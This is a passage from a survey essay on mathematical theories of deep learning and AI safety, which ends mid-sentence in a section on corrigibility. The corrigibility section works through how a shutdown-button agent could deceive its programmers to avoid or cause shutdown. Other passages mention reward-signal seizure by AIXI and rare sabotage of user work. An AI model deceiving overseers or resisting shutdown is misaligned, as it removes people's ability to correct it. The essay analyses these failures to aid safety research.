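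A large number of parts does not by itself make a system hard to describe. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, far more than the number of weights in any network, yet the ideal gas law describes it in one line. Lillicrap and Kording explain why this does not carry over easily to brains, and their reasons also apply to trained networks. Gas molecules are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. Likewise, swapping two weights in a trained network may change its answers, because training has given each weight a particular role. Before training, the units in a layer are interchangeable, so a network starts out rather like a gas and becomes less like one as it learns.

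Lillicrap and Kording add that no compact model of the brain's computations could perform tasks such as recognising objects, because it would lack the knowledge those tasks need. This is a good argument that no short model could replace a working network. It is less damaging to a theory that predicts the network's error, since such a theory doesn't have to perform the network's task, just as the gas law doesn't have to simulate molecules.

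The claim about statistics is too strong. Stein and Raidl describe a standard model of predators and prey, in which the number of prey affects how often each predator hunts successfully, and successful hunts reduce the number of prey. This feedback makes individual hunts practically impossible to predict, but two equations describe the populations and show them rising and falling in cycles. Some statistics about networks don't require the network's parts to be independent. For example, a held-out test requires independently drawn photographs, but it works however strongly the weights depend on one another.

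There is better evidence that networks are hard to decompose. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, criticises attempts to reverse-engineer networks from their units and connections. One of its examples is a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. These components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

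Hendrycks and Hiscott also observe that removing entire layers from a model often leaves its overall behaviour unchanged. They infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts. But this result is odd for a system whose parts supposedly cannot be separated without distorting the whole. Redundancy is a more likely explanation, and it makes decomposition difficult in a different way, because removing a component reveals little about what it did if others can take over.

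Decomposition sometimes works. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) mentions the discovery of induction heads, small mechanisms in language models that detect a repeated sequence and continue it. This discovery helped researchers design better models of another type. So the claim that networks are too connected to decompose is partly true, and how far it holds probably depends on the task.

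Even if all the premises were true, they would not rule out a mathematical theory. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, as Hendrycks and Hiscott point out, but they do forecast the weather successfully using equations for pressure, temperature and wind. Complexity is a reason to look for the right level of description. Nobody can be sure in advance that a good level exists for networks, but the argument gives no reason to think it doesn't, unless "complex" just means "hard to analyse", and then the argument is circular.

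### Can a huge model have a short explanation?

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more specific argument about size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and a billion times smaller. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A shorter account must leave things out, and it will tend to omit the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the cases where a system does something dangerous.

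The size of the file overstates the problem, since many networks compress well. But Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that engineers could not readily reduce networks trained on ImageNet to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, which is still too many for anyone to understand by reading them.

A network can also be described briefly by the code that trains it. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and together with the training data and the random starting weights, they determine the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording infer that people understand how networks learn much better than what networks have learned, and for the same reason they advise neuroscientists to study learning in brains. But the code is little use for predicting what the classifier will do with a cat on a lawn, because the only general way to get the answer from it is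 to run it.

Potts responds to the wider view that faithful explanations of complex systems must become too complicated to be useful. He says neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up on, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is encouraging but doesn't really answer the original argument, which already grants that researchers can see everything inside the network. Potts acknowledges that he has no safety success story so far, and says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make it misbehave.

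Safety questions are usually about one property of a model. The answer to "does this classifier rely on the sofa?" can be short even if a full account of the classifier would be very long. The argument about rare cases is strongest when the property has to hold for every possible input, because then the explanation must cover every exception. Even then, a person might not need to understand the whole explanation. A computer can check a proof millions of lines long, although finding one for a large network may be computationally infeasible.

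### Explanations that failed or remain in dispute

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that researchers often find a convincing explanation and then discover exceptions. The best-known case concerns batch normalisation, a technique that Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced in 2015. During training, the network processes examples in batches. For each unit, the technique subtracts the batch average $\mu$ from the unit's value $x$ and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$:

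$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The network then applies a scale and an offset that it learns along with its other weights. One image classifier trained this way reached the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps.

When the early layers of a network change, the later layers receive different inputs and have to readjust. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift, and thought that batch normalisation helped by keeping the average and spread of those inputs steady. Engineers adopted the technique almost everywhere, and this natural explanation spread with it.

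In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at MIT tested the explanation by adding random noise just after the normalisation and changing the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the later layers' inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation, so training should have been much worse if the explanation were right. But the noisy network trained almost as fast as the ordinary normalised one, and faster than the one without normalisation. The researchers proposed that normalisation makes the loss surface smoother, so that the slope at one point is a better guide to the slope a step away. Others have suggested further mechanisms.

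For three years, then, a standard tool was useful even though the standard explanation of it was probably wrong. That supports the view that engineering success in deep learning is poor evidence of understanding. But one fairly cheap experiment seriously weakened the explanation, which shows that deep learning can be studied scientifically.

The dispute about emergent abilities is harder to settle. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google collected tasks, such as adding three-digit numbers, on which small language models scored about as well as chance while models above a certain size did much better. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Complex Systems for AI Safety*, part of Hendrycks's textbook AI Safety Book, concludes that a small system's safety does not guarantee a large one's, because new properties can "switch on"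 as systems grow.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of completely correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement in arithmetic looked much smoother. They also found that over 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

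This explains a good deal, but the worry remains. Someone who asks whether a model can carry out a cyberattack cares about the complete attack, not partial credit. Predicting a jump also requires knowing in advance which smoothly changing quantity to measure. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks models performed at chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, even with scores that gave partial credit. Some jumps are probably artefacts of scoring and others are not, and no theory yet predicts which to expect.

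### Which obstacles rule out a theory

Of these obstacles, only the no-free-lunch theorem is a proof of impossibility, and it rules out only a universal theory that assumes nothing about the data. The case against predicting individual weights rests on experiments and on the failure to solve the equations. Stein and Raidl go further, arguing that some of the opacity may be irreducible because sensitivity and feedback are part of how networks learn. They suspect that trying to reduce it is a "pipe dream" unless people build interpretable systems from the outset. But they also recommend borrowing coarser descriptions from the study of natural complex systems, and acknowledge that such descriptions can have exact equations despite feedback. Their pessimism is therefore most convincing about fine detail. In the two-weight network, for example, one has to know the starting point to predict the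 final weights, but not to predict that their product will be 3.

Experiments would have to determine how far any such coarse theory applies. Researchers constantly test whether a network still performs well when its data changes, but Stein and Raidl know of no study that has tested whether an explanation of training still holds after such a change.

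## What mathematics already describes

Coarse descriptions of training already exist, and some of them predict experiments closely. Simon and colleagues collected them in April 2026 and argue that five lines of work are merging into learning mechanics, which treats training roughly as physicists treat motion, with the network moving through the space of possible weights and the gradient acting as the force. The five lines are networks simple enough to solve exactly, limits of infinite size, laws found by measurement, rules for choosing training settings, and patterns that recur across very different networks.

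### Networks simple enough to solve

The two-weight network from the last section, with loss $(w_1w_2-3)^2$, has a full solution. Write $s$ for the target (3 in this case) and $u$ for the product of the weights. If the weights start equal and the steps are very small, the product follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 4u(s-u)$$

This is the continuous-time counterpart of the logistic map, but its solutions are never chaotic. The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at $s$. It reaches half its target at time $\ln(s/u_0-1)/4s$, where $u_0$ is its starting value, so the network learns large targets sooner than small ones. Suppose a network contains two such pairs of weights, with targets 3 and 1, and every weight starts at 0.1. When the first pair is halfway to its target, the second has reached only 6 per cent of its own.

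In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinear units, can behave the same way. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights suit the task, training can be described by separate equations of this kind, one for each independent pattern that links inputs to outputs. The network learns the strongest patterns first. Networks with nonlinear units also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, so this order of learning may partly explain the preference for simplicity, a question Wilson left open.

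Very small steps also leave the quantity $w_1^2-w_2^2$ unchanged throughout training. Like conservation laws in physics, this one comes from a symmetry, because doubling one weight and halving the other does not change the output. It makes it possible to calculate the final weights as well as their product. If the weights start at 2 and 0, the difference of their squares stays at 4, and since their product must end at 3, they finish at about 2.37 and 1.27. Simon and colleagues report similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks, although the larger, noisier steps of ordinary training break them slightly.

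The solvable models are still much simpler than real networks. A deep linear network is linear in its input, and the straight-line approximation above is linear in the network's weights. Theorists have solved a few special cases that, like real networks, are nonlinear in both, but they have not solved the general case.

### Infinitely wide networks

Theorists can let the number of units in each layer go to infinity, as physicists do with molecules to derive the gas law, and then they need to track only the population of units as a whole.

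How much individual units change during training depends on how one takes the infinite-width limit. Suppose the output is the sum of contributions from 10,000 units, divided by 100, the square root of their number. If every unit's contribution shifts by 0.01 in a helpful direction, the sum changes by 100 and the output by 1, so the network can learn a task while its individual units hardly change. If one divides by 10,000 instead, each contribution has to shift by 1 to have the same effect. Theorists call the first kind of training lazy and the second kind rich.

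Lazy training is the easier kind to calculate. Its central object is the neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's answer to input $x$. The kernel measures how far a training step that changes the answer to $x$ also changes the answer to $x'$. In the lazy limit it stays fixed during training, so one can work out the final network without training it. But a lazy network cannot develop new internal features. Rich training allows that, at the price of harder mathematics.

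The distinction also appears in networks of ordinary size. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a 200-unit network learns to imitate a three-unit network. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and clustered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved.

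Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has made it precise. They say it would be refuted by a general benefit of finite size that cannot be obtained any other way. Infinitely deep networks have at least two limits, which lead to different solutions, and it is unclear which matters more.

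### Laws found by measurement

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained several hundred language models and fitted a scaling law of the form

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The fitted values are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second and third terms are about 0.083 and 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Ten times as many weights would lower it by 0.045, and ten times as much data by 0.078. An engineer with a fixed budget can use such figures to decide how to split it between weights and data before an expensive training run.

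The exponents are harder to determine than the formula suggests. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted data from the same experiments in 2024, they got about 0.37 for $\beta$. Theorists have proposed several explanations of why the loss follows power laws, most based on structure in the data. None of these explanations can yet reliably predict the exponents in advance. Simon and colleagues regard such a prediction as the decisive test, and it's a good one because a single number would have to reflect the data, the architecture and the training method together.

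A less famous law concerns the curvature of the loss surface. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature $c$, the loss is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}cx^2$, where $x$ is a weight's displacement from the bottom, and one step of gradient descent moves $x$ to $(1-\eta c)x$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a curvature of 18, each step multiplies $x$ by −0.8, so the weight swings from side to side and settles at the bottom. With a curvature of 22, the factor is −1.2 and the swings grow. This happens whenever the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

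In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using all the training images at every step, and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. At each learning rate $\eta$, the sharpness rose to the boundary at $2/\eta$ and then hovered there, although textbook advice would be to stay well below it. The loss still continued to fall over the longer run. They named this regime the edge of stability.

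The two-weight network suggests why training survives instability. At a solution its sharpness is $2(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, which is 14.4 for the weights 2.37 and 1.27 but only 12 for two equal weights of 1.73. Suppose the weights are close to the unequal solution and someone raises the learning rate to 0.15. The stability boundary is now 13.3, so that solution is unstable and the weights begin to swing. Each swing shrinks $w_1^2-w_2^2$, which would stay constant under tiny steps, and this brings the weights closer to equality, where the surface is flatter. Eventually the sharpness falls below 13.3 and the swings die away.

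In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues gave a more general account of this effect. Cohen and others later showed that an equation combining smooth descent with a penalty on curvature closely predicts the whole path of training in realistic networks, at least when every step uses all the data. In real networks something keeps pushing the sharpness back up, so it hovers instead of settling lower, and nobody has explained this upward push quantitatively. It is also unclear how curvature affects which features a network learns and how well it generalises.

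### Tuning a small network to train a large one

Engineers choose many settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts, such as the learning rate. Values that work well for a small network often work badly for a large one, and a company can't afford to train its largest model dozens of times to find the right ones.

Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues used the infinite-width theory to get around this problem in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They first showed that when they widened the layers of a simple image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units, the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about ten, and the wide network trained very badly at the narrow network's best rate.

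A linear network with one hidden layer of $n$ units shows the cause. If its two lists of weights are $U$ and $V$, its output for an input $x$ is $(V\cdot U)x$. A training step adds some multiple $\theta$ of $U$ to $V$, which adds $\theta\,(U\cdot U)x$ to the output. Because $U\cdot U$ is a sum of $n$ squares, it is roughly proportional to $n$, so the same step has about 32 times the effect in the network with 8,192 units as in one with 256. Dividing the learning rate for $V$ by $n$ removes the difference. The researchers' Maximal Update Parametrization prescribes a factor of this kind for the starting weights and learning rate of each layer, so engineers can tune a small network and copy its settings to a large one.

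Tensor Programs V tuned training settings on small models and copied them to large ones. Settings from a model of 40 million weights gave better results than those published for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion, and the tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. Settings from a model of 13 million weights beat the published results of BERT-large, which has 350 million, and the tuning took about as much compute as one full training run of BERT-large.

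The recipe does not cover settings that control regularisation, and its extension to different depths, batch sizes and training times rests on experiments, not on the theory. Simon and colleagues add that the theory describes the limit of infinite width, which doesn't fully explain why the recipe works so well at ordinary widths. Sceptics argue that engineers could have found the rules by experiment or from a toy model, and the calculation with $U$ and $V$ suggests that they are partly right. Still, theorists found the recipe, and it saves money on real systems.

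### Do different networks learn the same thing?

Some evidence suggests that different networks learn similar solutions. For example, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Without such similarities, we would learn little about other networks by testing a theory on one.

Other evidence comes from comparing representations. A network's representation of an input is the list of its units' outputs. Two networks may have different numbers of units, so researchers give both the same items and check whether items that are close together in one network's representation are also close together in the other's. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that language models' representations become more similar to those of vision models as the language models get better at language. They proposed the Platonic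 Representation Hypothesis, the hypothesis that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Part of this convergence came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores regardless of what they have learned. They used random permutations to estimate the score expected by chance, and corrected for it. The apparent convergence then largely disappeared under measures that compare the overall shape of two representations. The representations still matched in which items were near neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

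*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated the two issues. It found robust convergence in relations between items, both locally and across the whole representation, and much weaker convergence in distances. Two maps can both show Lyon nearer to Geneva than to Paris and still give different distances between the cities. So the hypothesis is partly right, but anyone who wants to apply a result from one network to another has to know whether that result depends on distances.

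### A theorem about every architecture

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often certain language models produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Unlike almost everything described so far, this result from learning theory does not depend on how the model is built or trained.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. The training data will contain only some of these. By the Good–Turing estimate, a classical result in statistics, the probability that the next fact will be missing from the data is close to the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once. If half the lunch reports in the data describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else, about half of all new reports will describe lunches that the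 data do not contain.

A language model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up in real text with that same probability on average. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration. Such a model has to reserve roughly the right share of its output for lunches it has never seen. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, so nearly all of that share goes to falsehoods. With probability at least 99 per cent,

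$$h \ge m - c - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $h$ is the hallucination rate, $m$ the share of facts that appear once, $c$ the degree of miscalibration, $F/H$ the ratio of true statements to possible false ones, and $n$ the number of training documents. Suppose half the facts appear once, miscalibration is 0.05, there are a million false lunches for every true one, and the model has seen a million documents. Then at least 44 per cent of its statements about lunches are false.

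For birthdays there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term of the bound is 0.82 and the bound is vacuous. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter argument. It proves that a model's error rate when it generates statements is at least about twice its error rate when someone uses its probabilities to sort valid statements from invalid ones. In the main inequality, the penalty is the ratio of valid statements to errors, without the factor of 300. So if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the data appear once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The result also allows for prompts and for models that can answer "I don't know".

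The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that, given the data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It gives no reason to expect hallucinations about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about capital cities, which appear often in the data.

People draw opposite conclusions from it. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, published in November 2026, Santosh Vempala calls hallucinations inevitable because models are calibrated to limited data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says they are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Both statements can be true if the first is about models that have only learned to predict text and the second is about finished products, which later training can make less calibrated and more cautious. However, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that, under similar assumptions, any model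 that produces statements absent from its training data, calibrated or not, will very probably hallucinate, and that more data alone won't fix this.

This is a universal characterisation of the kind Hendrycks and Woodside thought deep learning resists. It covers every architecture because its assumptions are about the facts rather than the network's internals. It describes a limit on what models can do well, so it does not guarantee good behaviour.

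It has still led to practical advice. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling models how a test will be scored. If a wrong answer loses three points and a correct one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure.

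### Singular learning theory

Some safety researchers are hopeful about singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Its main quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights.

If a loss depends on two weights as $u^2+v^2$, the settings with a loss below $\epsilon$ fill a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$ instead, an opposite change in $v$ cancels any change in $u$, so the settings with low loss fill a strip whose area is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$. The exponent is the learning coefficient $\lambda$, which is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. The network that multiplies two weights to get 3 also has a coefficient of ½, because a curve of weights solves the task.

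*Patterning* (2026) explains why this matters for learning. If two solutions have the same loss, a Bayesian statistician, who weighs all possible settings in light of the data, will prefer the one with the smaller coefficient. More generally, with $n$ examples, the statistician will prefer the solution with the lowest total of roughly $nL+\lambda\ln n$, where $L$ is the loss and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.001 lower than a simple one but a coefficient 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, its first term is 10 lower and its second is 92 higher, so the statistician prefers the simple solution. With a million examples, the first term is 1,000 lower and the second is 138 higher, so the statistician prefers the complicated one. On this view, learning should proceed in stages. However, gradient descent is not Bayesian statistics, so we need experiments to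 find out whether real networks follow the same pattern.

Calculating the coefficient exactly is generally difficult and requires a separate analysis for each model, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). In practice, researchers estimate it by randomly perturbing the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used such estimates to divide the training of a small language model into five stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists. The model first learned common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. It then formed components that attend to the previous token, followed by induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Hoogland and colleagues did not determine the main change in the fifth stage.

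Results on larger models are more mixed. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, at 154 points during its training. The task was to close nested brackets correctly. They first removed or altered components to find which ones the model used for this task, and identified 26 of its 144 components. They then checked whether they could identify the same components from the geometry of the loss.

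At the end of training, ranking the components by their estimated coefficients agreed fairly well with ranking them by the damage their removal caused, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. During training, changes in how steeply the loss rises around a component tracked changes in that component's importance, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But this was mostly a trend shared by the whole model, because comparing each component with the median component gave almost the same figure, 0.50. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of disturbing the weights moved each one by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, which casts some doubt on earlier estimates for large models. The theory seems useful for detecting when something changes in a network, but so far it is much less useful for identifying what changed.

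### Whether averages are enough for safety

Simon and colleagues say they want accurate predictions of average behaviour more than rigorous worst-case limits. Several of the results above succeed when tested by experiment. The theory still cannot explain why some training methods consistently beat plain gradient descent on large language models, and it has no agreed mathematical definition of a feature.

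Sceptics object that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues accept this and expect progress to be slow. They argue that partial theories are useful in the meantime, and point to hyperparameter transfer, new training methods and ways of tracing a model's answers back to its training data. Critics find this list thin for a paper with such a confident title, and complain that learning mechanics has mostly explained things engineers already knew. That complaint seems fair about the work so far, with hyperparameter transfer as the main exception, but it's less convincing as a prediction of what the field will achieve.

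A more serious doubt for safety is whether accurately predicting a model's loss helps predict what the model will do. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work in one response out of a million, and each of these responses adds 10 to the loss. The average loss, around 1.94, rises by only 0.00001. No scaling law is accurate enough to distinguish this model from a harmless one. Theorists could analyze hallucination partly because it is common, which makes its average rate worth predicting.

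Simon and colleagues do not really dispute this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they place their own work farthest from psychology. They offer safety researchers mostly indirect help. A good theory of training would give regulators clearer terms for describing these systems. It might also show when interpretability researchers' working assumptions are justified, for instance that a network stores each concept as a direction in the space of its units' outputs, or that a few components carry out a given task. Those researchers currently have to test such assumptions one network at a time.

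## Agent foundations: what was proved and why the programme shrank

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began with a system's goals, which learning mechanics barely addresses. From about 2013 to 2016 its main work was agent foundations, the mathematics of how idealised agents should reason, make decisions and change themselves. This work rarely involved neural networks, because nobody yet knew what kind of machine would first match human intelligence.

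### An ideal agent that nobody can run

In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that can learn to act in any environment a computer could simulate. At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the environment works. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI drops every program whose output contradicts what it has observed and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward according to the rest. Hutter took the preference for short programs from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction.

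In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same idea to define a score for the intelligence of any agent $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in it. AIXI gets the highest possible score. This characterisation of an agent is about as universal as one can imagine, but nobody can run AIXI. Some programs never finish, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so no computer can work out the weights exactly.

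In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), which set out MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein admired this work but thought it addressed the wrong question. AIXI stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and observations, whereas a real machine is part of the world and can damage its own memory. AIXI also maximizes only its reward signal, so its best strategy may be to seize control of whatever delivers that signal. Rewarding it for something in the world instead, such as the amount of diamond, creates another difficulty. If the goal defines diamond as an arrangement of atoms and the agent comes to model the world with quantum physics, it needs a way to identify those atoms in the new model.

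### Why study agents in general

The agent foundations programme aimed to establish exactly what problem an intelligent machine should solve, and why a particular machine could be expected to solve it. Its researchers accepted that they couldn't answer the second question until there was a machine to study. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* likewise focuses on general concepts because "little is known about the design" of future systems.

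Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but Shannon's description makes clear what practical chess programs approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to find a similar description of intelligence in general, and argued that theory should come first where mistakes could cost lives.

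The comparison is a little generous to their agenda. Shannon could take the fixed rules of chess and an agreed definition of winning for granted, but nobody could write down the equivalents for an agent in the real world.

The agenda covered world models, decision theory, reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, reasoning about smarter agents, tolerance of human error, and learning human values. It left out program verification because many people already worked on that. It focused on problems that people could not safely hand over to early AI systems. For instance, an agent with a reason to deceive its makers is a poor choice to research how to remove that reason. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that the work might prove irrelevant, but thought that waiting was worse. In the online discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a reader doubted that a useful theory of safety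 could come before advanced machines, and said that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It is considering building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot foresee every move of a successor smarter than itself, so it has to approve the successor on general grounds. The natural argument is that the successor will act only when $T$ proves the action safe, and that whatever $T$ proves is true.

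The agent cannot prove the second half of that argument. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". Trusting $T$ about $\varphi$ then means proving $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

where $\vdash$ means "proves". A proof system can therefore trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove the statement, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains. If the agent could show, for every action, that a proof of safety in $T$ implies safety, it could immediately prove that every action is safe. If $T$ also proves that some action is unsafe, $T$ contradicts itself.

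Löb's proof uses a sentence $\psi$ that amounts to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Any system strong enough for arithmetic contains such sentences. If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves that it has proved $\psi$, and from these two results it proves $\varphi$. This reasoning can be formalized in $T$, so $T$ proves that if $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is provable too. Suppose $T$ also proves that if $\varphi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is true. Then $T$ proves that if $\psi$ is provable, $\varphi$ is true. This is $\psi$ itself, so $T$ proves $\psi$ and therefore $\varphi$.

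One way around the obstacle is to give the parent a stronger system than its successor. If the parent has an extra axiom stating that $T$ is sound, it can approve a successor that uses plain $T$. But each generation then has one axiom fewer than the last, so a parent that starts with ten extra axioms can begin a chain of only ten trusted successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions another option, which is to forbid the successor to act and use it only as an assistant that proves theorems, but this gives up most of the reason for building it.

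One reason to insist on proof is that small risks add up when an agent rewrites itself many times. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, a million rewrites have a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Soares and Fallenstein also pointed out that engineers already use formal logic when they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software.

The result assumes an agent that acts only on proofs in a fixed formal system, and few people expect to build one. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated this objection and replied that many of the same obstacles had carried over to early probabilistic logics. But Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning (recounted in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). Logicians still run into the obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the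 usual logics of knowledge and belief in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent when an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and proposes two consistent replacements. The theorem therefore limits certainty about oneself, but a reasoner that accepts 99.9 per cent confidence may escape it.

Löb's theorem also has a constructive use. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can read each other's code. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so their proof system can prove that "provably, both cooperate" implies "both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that both cooperate.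 Against a program that always defects, they find no such proof and defect.

### Corrigibility: the button nobody could define

An agent that maximises almost any fixed quantity will get more of it if it stays switched on, an argument that later researchers developed into theorems about power-seeking. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether programmers could remove this incentive. They called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. As a test case they took an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, with five properties:

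1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing of the button.
4. It builds new agents, or changes itself, only in ways that preserve obedience to shutdown.
5. Otherwise it does its ordinary job.

In the model, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Under the simplest proposal, the agent gets a score for its job if they don't press the button and a fixed score $c$ for shutting down if they do.

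An example shows why the shutdown reward $c$ is hard to choose. Suppose that the job is worth 10 and that the programmers will press the button with a probability of one half. The agent can deceive them into pressing it only 10 per cent of the time, but this reduces the value of the job to 9. Honest behaviour is then worth $5 + 0.5c$ and deception $8.1 + 0.1c$, so the agent does better by deceiving them if $c$ is below 7.75. If it can instead raise the probability of a press to 90 per cent, with the same reduction in the job's value, it will do so whenever $c$ exceeds 10.25. As that reduction gets smaller, the safe range shrinks towards exactly 10. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. A reward that is too low gives the agent a reason to protect itself, and one that is too high might lead it to do harm on purpose so that someone switches it off.

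Setting $c$ to 10 works only while the job is worth 10. If the agent has a stroke of luck and its prospects improve, it will again want to avoid shutdown. Armstrong had proposed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the score automatically. Let $U_N$ be the score for the job and $U_S$ a score for shutting down properly. After an action $a$, a press earns the agent $U_S + f(a)$, where

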